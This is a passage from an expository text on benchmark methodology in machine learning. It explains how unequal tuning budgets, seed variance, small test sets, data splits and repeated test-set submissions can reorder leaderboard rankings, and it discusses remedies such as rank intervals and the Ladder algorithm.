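RoBERTa's budget went mostly to compute and data, with less going to hyperparameter trials, and the ranking changed only when all three grew. When Liu and colleagues trained their own version of the smaller BERT on the original 16 gigabytes of text, it scored 78.7 on the validation set of SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of SQuAD, against a published 76.3 for BERT. Changing the input format and dropping next-sentence prediction, BERT's second training task, added only about one more point, bringing the best score to 79.7. An XLNet of the same size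 trained on the same text had scored 81.3, and it also led on MultiNLI and on a reading test taken from school exams. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might also improve the other methods, but they did not test this.

### Changing the Transformer without retuning it

BERT, XLNet and nearly all of today's language models are built on the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Researchers have since proposed many ways to improve it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of these modifications on a model with 223 million parameters. They used the same hyperparameters for every version, except that a few had a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement.

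"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" tested whether some modifications needed different settings by retuning one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Before retuning, its prediction error after 65,536 training steps was 2.40, against 2.182 for the unmodified Transformer. Only two of 25 new configurations improved on 2.40. The better one reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap but still trailed the unmodified Transformer.

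Narang and colleagues argue that a useful modification should work without special tuning. They add that if the settings explained the poor results, at least a few modifications should have happened to suit them, and very few did. This reasonably addresses whether modifications help developers who keep their existing settings. It doesn't show which design is best once each has been tuned, because every modification was tested with settings that Google had developed for T5, a model almost identical to the baseline.

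A recent update, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), compared 19 modifications, almost all newer, with a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters, again without tuning each one. Only two beat the baseline on a 12-task average after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train stably at 3 billion parameters, as did two other modifications. Zhao and colleagues accept that different settings might have made these three train stably. Without a search, it is unknown whether HybridNorm would then have kept its lead at the larger size.

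### A 2026 reversal from eight configurations each

Han (2026) reports a reversal within a single paper, *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*. The hierarchical model repeatedly runs two shared blocks instead of stacking separate layers. One block updates at every step and the other updates less often. Han compared this model with an ordinary four-layer Transformer of about the same size (1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters) by measuring prediction error on validation text after 10,000 training steps.

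With one fixed configuration per model, the Transformer had a lower error than the hierarchical model, 4.697 against 4.896 averaged over three random seeds. These errors correspond to perplexities of about 110 and 134. Han then tried eight configurations of each model, combining four learning rates with two warm-up periods, during which the learning rate rises to its peak. With this tuning, the hierarchical model had the lower error, 4.308 against 4.543, or a perplexity of about 74 against 94.

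The search results suggest that the ranking changed because the fixed comparison used too low a learning rate for the hierarchical model. That rate was about 0.00004, and nearly the same rate gave errors above 4.9 in the search. The model's best rate was almost four times higher, while the Transformer's fixed rate was much closer to its best one. Four of the hierarchical model's eight configurations beat every Transformer configuration, so its win did not depend on a single setting.

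The search used only one seed. In the fixed comparison, changing the seed moved each model's error by at most 0.02, far less than the gap of 0.235 in the search, but training might be less stable at the higher learning rates. The two models also had different sets of learning rates to choose from. The hierarchical model did best at the highest rate in its set, so an even higher rate might have worked better. Han also tested a flat model that repeats a single shared block. It lost throughout, with an error near 7.6, but it did not get the same eight-configuration search.

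Rankings can also keep changing after scores have levelled off. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers programs that learn to choose actions rather than language models, gave each algorithm up to 200 trials on each dataset. On tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a force, most of the improvement in scores came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach its 200-trial order. On tasks with a fixed list of possible actions, the ranking moved most of the way towards its 200-trial order in the first 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving. Comparisons of tuning software can also change with budget. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) audited 40 papers and, by rereading published curves, found that results for a tuning method called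 BOHB reversed as the budget changed.

### What an unequal comparison can still prove

According to Dodge and colleagues, a comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative, depending on which system won. If the system with the smaller budget won, the result is still valid. If the system with the larger budget won, its lead could come from the method, the budget or both. When the budgets are similar, a researcher can say that one system beats the other at that budget.

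If a model has a higher validation score than its rival after fewer tuning trials, it will still lead when both have had the same number, because a developer who keeps the best configuration found so far can't lower the score by running more trials. Suppose B scores 85 after five trials and A scores 84 after 100. If B's developer runs another 95, B's best score will still be at least 85. But if A scores 85 after 100 trials and B scores 84 after five, another 95 trials might leave B behind at 84.2 or put it ahead at 87.

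Dodge and colleagues apply the rule to the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for 1,500 rounds. If a new model beats this LSTM on a smaller tuning budget, that is evidence the new model is better, but a loss is very weak evidence that it is worse, because its developers might have stopped tuning too early.

The rule holds exactly for validation scores, but a longer search can occasionally pick a configuration that does worse on the test set. The rule also covers only the 100 trials that A's developer ran, and A might still win with 1,000. A model with a smaller budget can also win because of a single lucky trial. A win with fewer trials is therefore good evidence, and stronger when the margin is large.

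Tuning budgets are hard to count. The unmodified Transformer beat the Universal Transformer even though the latter was given 25 extra configurations. But the unmodified Transformer had inherited its settings from T5, and the count leaves out the trials that went into T5. Newly proposed methods also benefit from uncounted tuning, because their creators have usually spent months adjusting them before they start counting trials.

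### Is an equal number of trials fair?

Dodge and colleagues doubt that giving each model the same number of tuning trials makes a comparison fair. Their logistic regression and convolutional network had different hyperparameters with different ranges, so 50 trials explored one space more thoroughly than the other. Equal counts also don't account for the experience researchers have in choosing ranges for popular models, which they lack for a new design.

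The compute each trial uses matters too. Han's search gave each model eight configurations, but the hierarchical model took two to three times as long per training step as the Transformer. With the same compute, the Transformer could have had 16 to 24 configurations. More trials probably wouldn't have let it catch up, at least with the same two hyperparameters, because its best learning rate was already in the middle of the range and the rates on either side did worse.

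An equal time budget gives a fast model many more tuning attempts than a slow one. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of models for biomedical tables, gives every model the same number of hours and caps most of them at 100 configurations. The paper calls these "not equally exhaustive searches" because the models differ in how long they take to fit, how often an attempt fails and how many settings there are to try. It therefore reports how many configurations each model completed.

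Which budget to equalise depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone with one graphics card and a weekend needs a comparison at equal time, which Dodge and colleagues' embedding curves provide. A reader who wants to know whether a design can do better in principle needs budgets large enough that the curves have flattened, which is what Melis and colleagues aimed for. No single budget serves both readers. A curve reported with its search ranges and the compute each trial uses comes closer, which is why Dodge and colleagues recommend fuller reporting over a rule that fixes the budget. Equal trial counts alone are not enough to support a claim of fairness, but that is no reason to leave the counts out.

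### How often do papers disclose the budget?

Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from the 2018 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, and found that only five gave the number of tuning trials. Of the 50, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 14% described how the researchers searched for them, and 8% gave the ranges searched.

Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist that asked for all of this, and language-processing conferences adopted a version of it in 2020. Authors had to say whether their paper included each item, but did not have to include it. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Compared with the 2018 sample, reporting appeared to rise for eight of the ten items that both sets covered. But fewer than half of the answers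 about the number of trials were "yes", and rates barely changed from one conference to the next.

Those figures probably make the checklist look more effective than it was, as Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge. The 2018 figures come from Dodge's team reading the papers, whereas the later ones come from authors' own answers. At NeurIPS 2019, a machine-learning conference with a similar form, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure falls to 27.7% if only claims confirmed by at least one reviewer are counted. Authors ticked "yes" to every item for about 6% of the language-processing submissions, and reviewers accepted these less often than average, which suggests that some authors were clicking through the form.

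The current form requires less detail about tuning. One question covers the hyperparameter search and the best values found, and another covers total compute, but none covers the number of trials. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examines the forms for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, the first year the conference published them. In the main track, 15.5% of the forms contained contradictory answers, such as "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. When authors answered "no" to a specific question, 44.9% of their explanations were blank or very short.

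The section on experiments did better than the rest, with high rates of "yes" and the fewest inadequate explanations. Neither study checked whether the papers contained what their authors said they did. Only the 2018 survey, of the three, is based on reading the papers, so this evidence doesn't show how much budget disclosure has improved. Companies that announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores don't have to fill in a conference form.

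## When does a small validation difference change the test ranking?

Even if every developer runs the same number of trials and reports them all, the leaderboard order can be wrong. Validation and test scores are noisy because developers measure them on limited sets of questions and because training involves random choices that differ between runs. A validation lead usually carries over to the test set when it is large compared with this noise, but many of the leads that decide the top places on a leaderboard are not that large.

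### Two systems half a point apart

Suppose system A would answer 85.0% of questions correctly in the long run and system B 84.5%. Both answer the same 2,000 validation questions, and on 10% of them exactly one of the two is right. Only these 200 questions affect the comparison, because the other 1,800 count equally for both systems. On average, A is right on 105 of the 200 and B on 95, so A leads by ten questions, or 0.5 percentage points.

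The standard error of the difference, or the typical size of its random error, is √(0.10 / 2,000), about 0.71 points. That is more than the true gap, so B, the worse system, scores higher in about 24% of samples.

The developer then scores both systems on 2,000 fresh test questions. A scores higher on both the validation and test sets 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76), and B scores higher on both 6% of the time. In the remaining 36% of cases, the two sets have different winners.

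Giving both systems the same questions removes a lot of noise, because the effect of drawing questions that are easy or hard for both cancels out. If A and B had answered different sets of 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 1.14 points, and B would score higher 33% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps and sizes, still assuming that the systems disagree on 10% of questions.

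| True gap (points) | Questions in each set | Worse system scores higher | Validation and test winners differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 44% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 36% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 6% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 8% | 14% |

When two systems differ by a tenth of a point, roughly the gap between the top GLUE systems in 2019, a validation set of 2,000 questions picks the better one barely more often than chance.

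A developer sees the validation lead but not the true gap. If the developer knows nothing else about the two systems, the test gap will scatter around the validation gap with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.71, or 1.0 points, because both sets add noise. A validation lead of 0.5 points then reverses on the test set 31% of the time, a lead of one point 16%, and a lead of two points 2%. With 10,000 questions in each set, the half-point lead reverses 13% of the time. These figures are all too low for a configuration that won a long search, because the winner's curse inflates its lead.

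### The same code with a new seed

So far, the two trained models have stayed fixed and only the questions have varied. Retraining a model with a new random seed also changes its score.

In 2016, Lample and colleagues published a system that finds the names of people, places and organisations in text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of its answers that are correct, was 90.94%. In the same year, Ma and Hovy reported 91.21% on the same test and concluded that their system was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, reran Lample's system with 41 seeds and Ma and Hovy's with 86. Lample's system had the higher median, 90.81% against 90.64%. None of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system, which scored from 89.99% to 91.00%, reached the published figure.

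Validation scores were little help in choosing a run of Lample's system. The run with the best validation score, 94.44%, got 90.31% on the test set. The run with the second-best validation score, 94.28%, was 0.16 points lower on validation but 0.69 points higher on the test set, at 91.00%.

Reimers and Gurevych concluded that Lample's system was better, but that conclusion applies to the two implementations rather than their designs. The designs differ mainly in how they represent the letters of a word. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both representations in otherwise identical networks, they found no significant difference on this task.

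*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) compared an approach with itself. Reimers and Gurevych trained one network 100,000 times on each of seven labelling tasks, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs at random into two groups. A significance test at the usual 5% level should find a difference between identical approaches in about 5% of comparisons. When they compared one run from each group, the test found a difference in 10.7% to 34.5% of comparisons, depending on the task.

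They then simulated tuning by taking 50 runs from each group, keeping the one with the best validation score, and comparing the two winners on the test set. The difference was still statistically significant in 9.4% to 29.1% of comparisons. On English names, the rate fell from 31% with single runs to 22% with the best of 50, and was still 21% with the best of 100.

The significance test works correctly, but it compares two trained models, and the better one's advantage may not reappear when both are retrained with the same code.

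In an example from Reimers and Gurevych, one model has a true score of 80% but scores two points lower on the validation set by chance, while another has a true score of 76% but scores two points higher. Both get 78%, so the developer can't tell them apart, yet they might get 81% and 75% on the test set. The smaller the validation set, the larger these errors, and the more the final test score depends on which model the developer happened to keep. Reimers and Gurevych therefore recommend a validation set about as large as the test set, although researchers often prefer a small one to save data for training.

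In their experiments, testing 25 runs from one group against 25 from the other solved the problem, reducing the false-difference rate to between 4.6% and 5.2%. Averaging also shrinks the gaps that chance can produce. On English names, 95% of the gaps between single runs were below 0.83 points, compared with 0.26 for averages of ten runs.

### Best-of-many seeds and early stopping

Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT sometimes failed outright on tasks with little training data, and Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, suggest that several restarts may be needed to get a usable model. They ran 20 restarts per experiment and reported the highest score. They also found that first training BERT on a larger labelled task made the restarts more consistent, even on tasks where it didn't raise the best score.

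In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how much the random seed alone could change BERT's scores. They fixed every hyperparameter and varied only the starting values of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters, and the order of the training examples. They ran every combination of 25 sets of starting values and 25 orders on three GLUE tasks, and of 15 and 15 on a fourth, for 2,100 runs in all. The two contributed about equally to the spread of scores.

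The best run reached 77.3% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, against about 70% in earlier reports on the same model. On MRPC, which tests paraphrase detection, the best run scored 91.4. That ranks it above two newer models on that task, RoBERTa with a published score of 90.9 and XLNet with 89.2.

These scores come from small validation sets. RTE's has 277 examples, so a single score near 77% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the best of 625 such scores must owe a good deal to luck. Dodge and colleagues also expect that the newer models would improve with the same treatment. The experiment is strong evidence that seeds can reorder a table of best scores, but it can't show how much of BERT's gain would carry over to new examples.

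Developers often also use early stopping, which means scoring a model on the validation set several times during training and keeping the version with the highest score. Dodge and colleagues compared scoring once at the end of training, once after each of three passes through the data, and ten times per pass. More frequent scoring gave higher expected validation scores. Some of that gain is real, since a model can get worse late in training, and some comes from having 30 chances at a lucky score instead of one. Two teams that each report "one run" may therefore have chosen from very different numbers of versions.

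A developer can also use early scores to abandon weak runs. On MRPC, with enough compute for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41, train each for 30% of the full run, and finish only the 11 most promising. The number of trials is then 41 if all the runs started are counted, or 11 if only the finished ones are.

### A different split, a different order

Most leaderboards use one fixed split of their data into training and test sets. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested whether the rankings of part-of-speech taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, depend on the split used. They took nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best score on the same widely used split. They replicated the results on that split, but some of the rankings did not reliably hold on randomly generated splits.

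Gorman and Bedrick (2019) recommend random splits because some tagger rankings from the standard split could not be reliably reproduced on random ones. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) ranked six taggers by training and testing them on many different splits of two datasets. Their method estimates the probability that one tagger will beat another and the probability that the two are practically equivalent, which a plain ranking does not show.

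Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are also too optimistic, because training and test examples still come from the same pool, whereas users bring text that differs from it. They discuss deliberately biased splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Random splits show whether a ranking depends on one arbitrary division of the data, while biased splits show whether it holds when the data change.

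Even with the split fixed, details that papers leave out can change a score. Crane (2018), in *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, varied several such details for one question-answering model, and the scores could differ by more than most of the improvements reported for the task.

### Which source of noise is largest?

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variance one at a time on five tasks, including two GLUE tasks with BERT and two image tasks. For each source, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. They also ran each hyperparameter search method 20 times, with 200 trials per search.

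Drawing a different sample of data caused the most variance. Changing the starting values generally caused less than half as much, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search. The variation was about the size of a typical published improvement on these tasks.

They then simulated comparisons in which they knew whether the new method was better. One rule was to train each method once and accept the new one if it won by a typical published margin. This rule accepted about 10% of new methods that were no better and missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements. Averaging 50 runs while keeping the same margin cut false acceptances to below 5% but raised the misses to about 90%.

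Bouthillier and colleagues propose running the two methods in many paired runs and counting how often the new one wins. The researcher accepts the new method if the count rules out an even match and is compatible with a win rate of at least 75%. In their simulations, this test gave about 5% false acceptances and 30% misses.

Repeated runs help less when they share some choices. Suppose a researcher changes only the starting values and keeps the same data split, example order and hyperparameters. Averaging the runs can't remove the luck in those fixed choices. If the scores of such runs have a correlation of 0.2, the average of any number of them is no more precise than the average of five fully independent runs. In the experiments, the average of up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting values was at best about as precise as the average of two independent runs. Varying everything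 except the hyperparameter search gave much more precise averages. It took 21 hours of compute for 100 runs, against 1,070 hours when each run had its own search.

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images and video, ran one finished model with three seeds on five tasks. The scores had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task, as expected when the model always picks its most likely next word. The paper warns against using that figure to compare models, because the choice of test questions causes much more error.

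*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the opposite. Its researchers retrained a model with the same data and settings, changing only the starting values of the trained part and the order of the examples. Scores on a 1,000-question test varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points they expected from the choice of questions. The two results are compatible because the first team reran a finished model and the second retrained one. The choice of questions matters most when comparing two finished models, but comparing two training recipes requires several training runs of each.

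Finished models are not always as steady as they were in the VANTAGE-Bench test. *MARO* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that language models' outputs vary between runs even at settings meant to prevent it, and that this variation can change rankings.

### How small a gap can a test set detect?

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In the example of two systems half a point apart, a significance test on 2,000 questions has a power of about 11%, and reaching 80% would take about 31,000 questions. Low power also means that statistically significant results tend to exaggerate the true difference. With 2,000 questions, a gap has to reach about 1.4 points to be significant, so any significant result in A's favour would show a lead at least 2.8 times or so its true size.

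In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest gap over the best system of May 2020 that could be detected with 80% power on each GLUE test set. They used the test predictions of ten strong models to measure how often such models agree. They also collected the improvements claimed in 14 papers, measured against the baseline each paper used. Their figure for SQuAD 2.0 comes from its leaderboard instead.

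| Test set | Examples | Smallest detectable gap (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Card and colleagues found that the average claimed improvement on MRPC and SST-2 was too small to detect reliably, and they suggest enlarging or retiring both datasets. Across all the comparisons they collected, they estimated that only 46% had adequate statistical power and that about half would have passed a significance test, which most of the papers had not reported.

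The same paper contains the best evidence that validation rankings can be trusted. For every pair of models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues compared the gap on the validation set with the gap on the test set. The correlation was 0.99. For Reimers and Gurevych's runs of a single network, the correlation between validation and test scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.42.

Both results fit the half-point example. SQuAD 2.0 submissions ranged from weak to excellent, and noise of a fraction of a point hardly matters between systems ten points apart. Runs of one network differ so little that most of the difference between them is noise. A validation set can therefore rank a whole leaderboard well overall but still order the top entries unreliably.

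### From score gaps to places

A small score difference moves an entry more places where scores are closer together. In the February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified that Xu and colleagues studied, three entries tied for fifth place with 76.8%. Solving one more of the 500 tasks, a gain of 0.2 points, would have put any of them ahead of the other two.

If the 13 entries that Xu and colleagues could not confidently separate were exactly equal and equally similar to one another, their order on a new set of tasks would be random. The leader would have a one in 13 chance of keeping first place, and entries would move by more than four places on average.

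An interval on each rank shows this uncertainty. Xu and colleagues used the same resampled rankings from which they estimated the leaders' luck to find the range of places that covered at least 80% of each entry's results. The two entries tied for first each had a range of 1 to 6. Of the three entries tied at 76.8%, two had a range of 3 to 15 and the third had a range of 3 to 16.

Entries are in the same group if all their ranges share at least one place. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one entry in the leading group. On a 50-task test of airline customer service, five of the seven models were in it. Requiring more certainty makes the group larger. On SWE-bench Verified, it grows from 13 entries at 80% certainty to 24 at 95%.

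Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build rank intervals from tests between pairs of models. If two of ten models are significantly better than model X and five are significantly worse, X ranks somewhere from third to fifth, but the data aren't enough to determine which. The method corrects for the number of tests because, with many comparisons, some would look significant by chance.

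*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests its method on simulated data where some models were truly tied. Intervals from ordinary resampling contained the true rank only about 66% of the time, compared with about 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues try to avoid the low coverage of ordinary resampling by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, such as 268 of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified.

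An interval also depends on what the reader wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 answers per model as a separate observation, almost every model had a clear rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger population, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. The first analysis describes only those exact questions and prompts, so a reader who wants to know which model will do best on a new subject needs the second.

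A model can clearly lead a ranking even when its confidence interval overlaps another model's. *TraceDance* (2026) scored nine models on 107 benchmarks of agent behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of the tests and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3%. Their 95% intervals overlap, yet Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resampled rankings. Benchmarks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the gap between their scores varies much less across resamples than either score does. The next four models all had ranges within places 2 to 5, and the last four within places 6 to 9. Because the paper used ordinary resampling, the ranges inside those two groups may be too narrow, but the leader's margin is large enough that this hardly affects first place.

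Rank intervals cover only the sources of noise that the researcher resamples. In an evaluation of eight models, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that the middle four kept their listed rank in only 27% to 48% of resamples. Recomputing the table under a second analysis rule, with the same models and answers, changed the ranks of three models, one of which rose from sixth to fourth.

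## Does tuning on the test set reorder a leaderboard?

Noise can reorder a leaderboard even when each developer evaluates on the test set only once. Many developers evaluate on it repeatedly and learn something about the answers from every score. In theory, this can make a leaderboard useless after a modest number of submissions, but the measured effects are much smaller. The order of the models mostly stays the same when every developer tunes on the test set, but it often changes when only some of them do.

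### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no training data. Suppose a leaderboard scores answers to 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and an attacker submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses. About half of the sheets score above 50% by luck, and those sheets average 50.6%. The attacker discards the rest and answers each question with the majority vote of the sheets that remain. The vote combines their slight advantages, so the new sheet scores about 61% on the leaderboard, though it would score about 50% on new questions.

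The best single sheet would score only about 52.6%. The attacker reaches 61% by using earlier scores to build a later submission. Researchers call such choices adaptive and the resulting inflation adaptive overfitting. Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles a common practice, in which a developer picks the better models from a large pool and combines them into one system.

When a developer fixes all k models before seeing any score, the largest gap between a test score and a true score grows roughly as √(log k / n), where n is the number of test examples. If the developer chooses models adaptively, based on earlier scores, the gap can grow as √(k/n), which is why *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the adaptive guarantee exponentially worse in k. In the guessing example, going from 1,000 sheets to 4,000 raises the best single sheet's score from 52.6% to 52.9%,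 but the majority vote's score from 61% to 71%.

### The worst-case theory

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many adaptive questions can be answered accurately from a dataset of n examples. If the organiser returns exact averages, as most leaderboards do, the limit is proportional to n, and one adaptive step is enough to cause large errors. The standard remedy is to use fresh data for every question, which few organisers can afford.

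An alternative is to add a little random noise to each answer computed from the test set, such as a model's score. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique that protects personal records by ensuring that changing any one record barely changes the output. If the scores barely depend on any single test example, a developer can't use them to fit a model to those particular examples. With simple noise, the number of questions that can be answered with n examples rises to about n². A much slower algorithm can answer nearly exponentially many, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can go far beyond n².

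*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the danger of tuning on held-back data with an experiment in which each label was a coin flip. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-back examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. She kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-back examples, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new ones.

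Their fix, Thresholdout, compares a model's training score with its held-back score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the held-back score is close to it. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back score with some noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

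A GLUE-style server can't use these methods directly because it receives only predictions and has no training score for comparison. Blum and Hardt add that the 2014 method requires hidden questions as well as hidden answers.

### The Ladder, step by step

The Ladder algorithm needs only the predictions. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and the algorithm stores the best score it has shown each team. It computes the test-set accuracy of each new submission. If that accuracy beats the stored score by more than the margin, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin, shows it, and stores it as the new best score. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

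| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy to beat | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | none | 80% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 82% | 81% |

After the second submission, the team knows only that the new version was not clearly better. The team can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse, and so can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

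In their proof, Blum and Hardt count the possible histories of feedback. With a one-point margin, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, so a history is fully described by when those rises happened and how large they were. A team that chooses each submission from past feedback can make only as many different submissions as there are possible histories, and Blum and Hardt apply the ordinary non-adaptive bound to all of them at once.

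Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the score the Ladder shows always stays close to the true score of the team's best submission so far. With k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, so extra submissions add very little to it. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder gets past the n² limit on submissions because it tracks only the best score and doesn't have to estimate every submission's score accurately.

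The bound is loose at realistic sizes. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, even the best margin guarantees only that the error is below about 22 points with 95% probability. With 50,000 examples, the limit is about 10 points. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulation, which used a version that sets its own margin by requiring each new submission to beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two. Under the guessing attack, the ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected for the best of that many random guesses.

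They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, so using it does little harm to honest entrants. Two entries in the final top ten swapped places and three in the public top ten moved, but the score differences involved were too small to be statistically significant.

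The Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples it needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest removing this assumption by running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

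The theory gives the worst case, and researchers have since checked how close real benchmarks come to it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that developers had tuned on for almost a decade. Most ImageNet papers had developed their models and reported their results on the same validation images. Recht and colleagues followed the original sources and labelling instructions as closely as they could to collect 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then scored existing models on them.

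Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting or harder images could explain such a drop. The newer, more accurate models lost the least, although overfitting should hurt them most because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was about 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points. A model that scored 90% on the old images would therefore score about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 95% would score about 88%, so the better model's lead grows from five points to eight and a half. On ImageNet, each additional point of old accuracy corresponded to 1.11 additional points of new accuracy.

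The difficulty of the images explains the drop better. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how often crowd workers agreed that an image matched its label. All the labels were correct, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between versions. On the images with the most agreement, models scored about two points higher than on the original set.

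The order of the models stayed almost the same on both benchmarks. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but the two had been only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would make the scores misleading without affecting the ranking.

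### What 120 contests showed

Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner test because the site splits each hidden test set at random into a public part, used to score submissions during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited these contests as clear evidence of overfitting because public scores were often higher than final ones.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting to the test set. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores differed by less than two points on average, in either direction. Five had larger gaps. Of those, one had a split that was not truly random, another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, and three had a public or private set of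 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. Many language benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and several GLUE tasks, are much smaller.

The study did find some overfitting among the best submissions. In one contest with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private part. In the four largest accuracy contests, the gaps between public and private scores were harder to explain by chance for the top submissions than for each team's first attempt, which is what adaptive overfitting would produce.

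Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because when many contestants have nearly the same public score, noise alone will reorder them on the private part of the test set, even if nobody has overfitted. Their results are therefore evidence that the scores are reliable, but much weaker evidence about who should have come first.

### Why the worst case is rare

Researchers may be using the Ladder algorithm without knowing it. Blum and Hardt, who proposed it, observe that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following it. Small, lucky fluctuations in the score then don't influence the next attempt.

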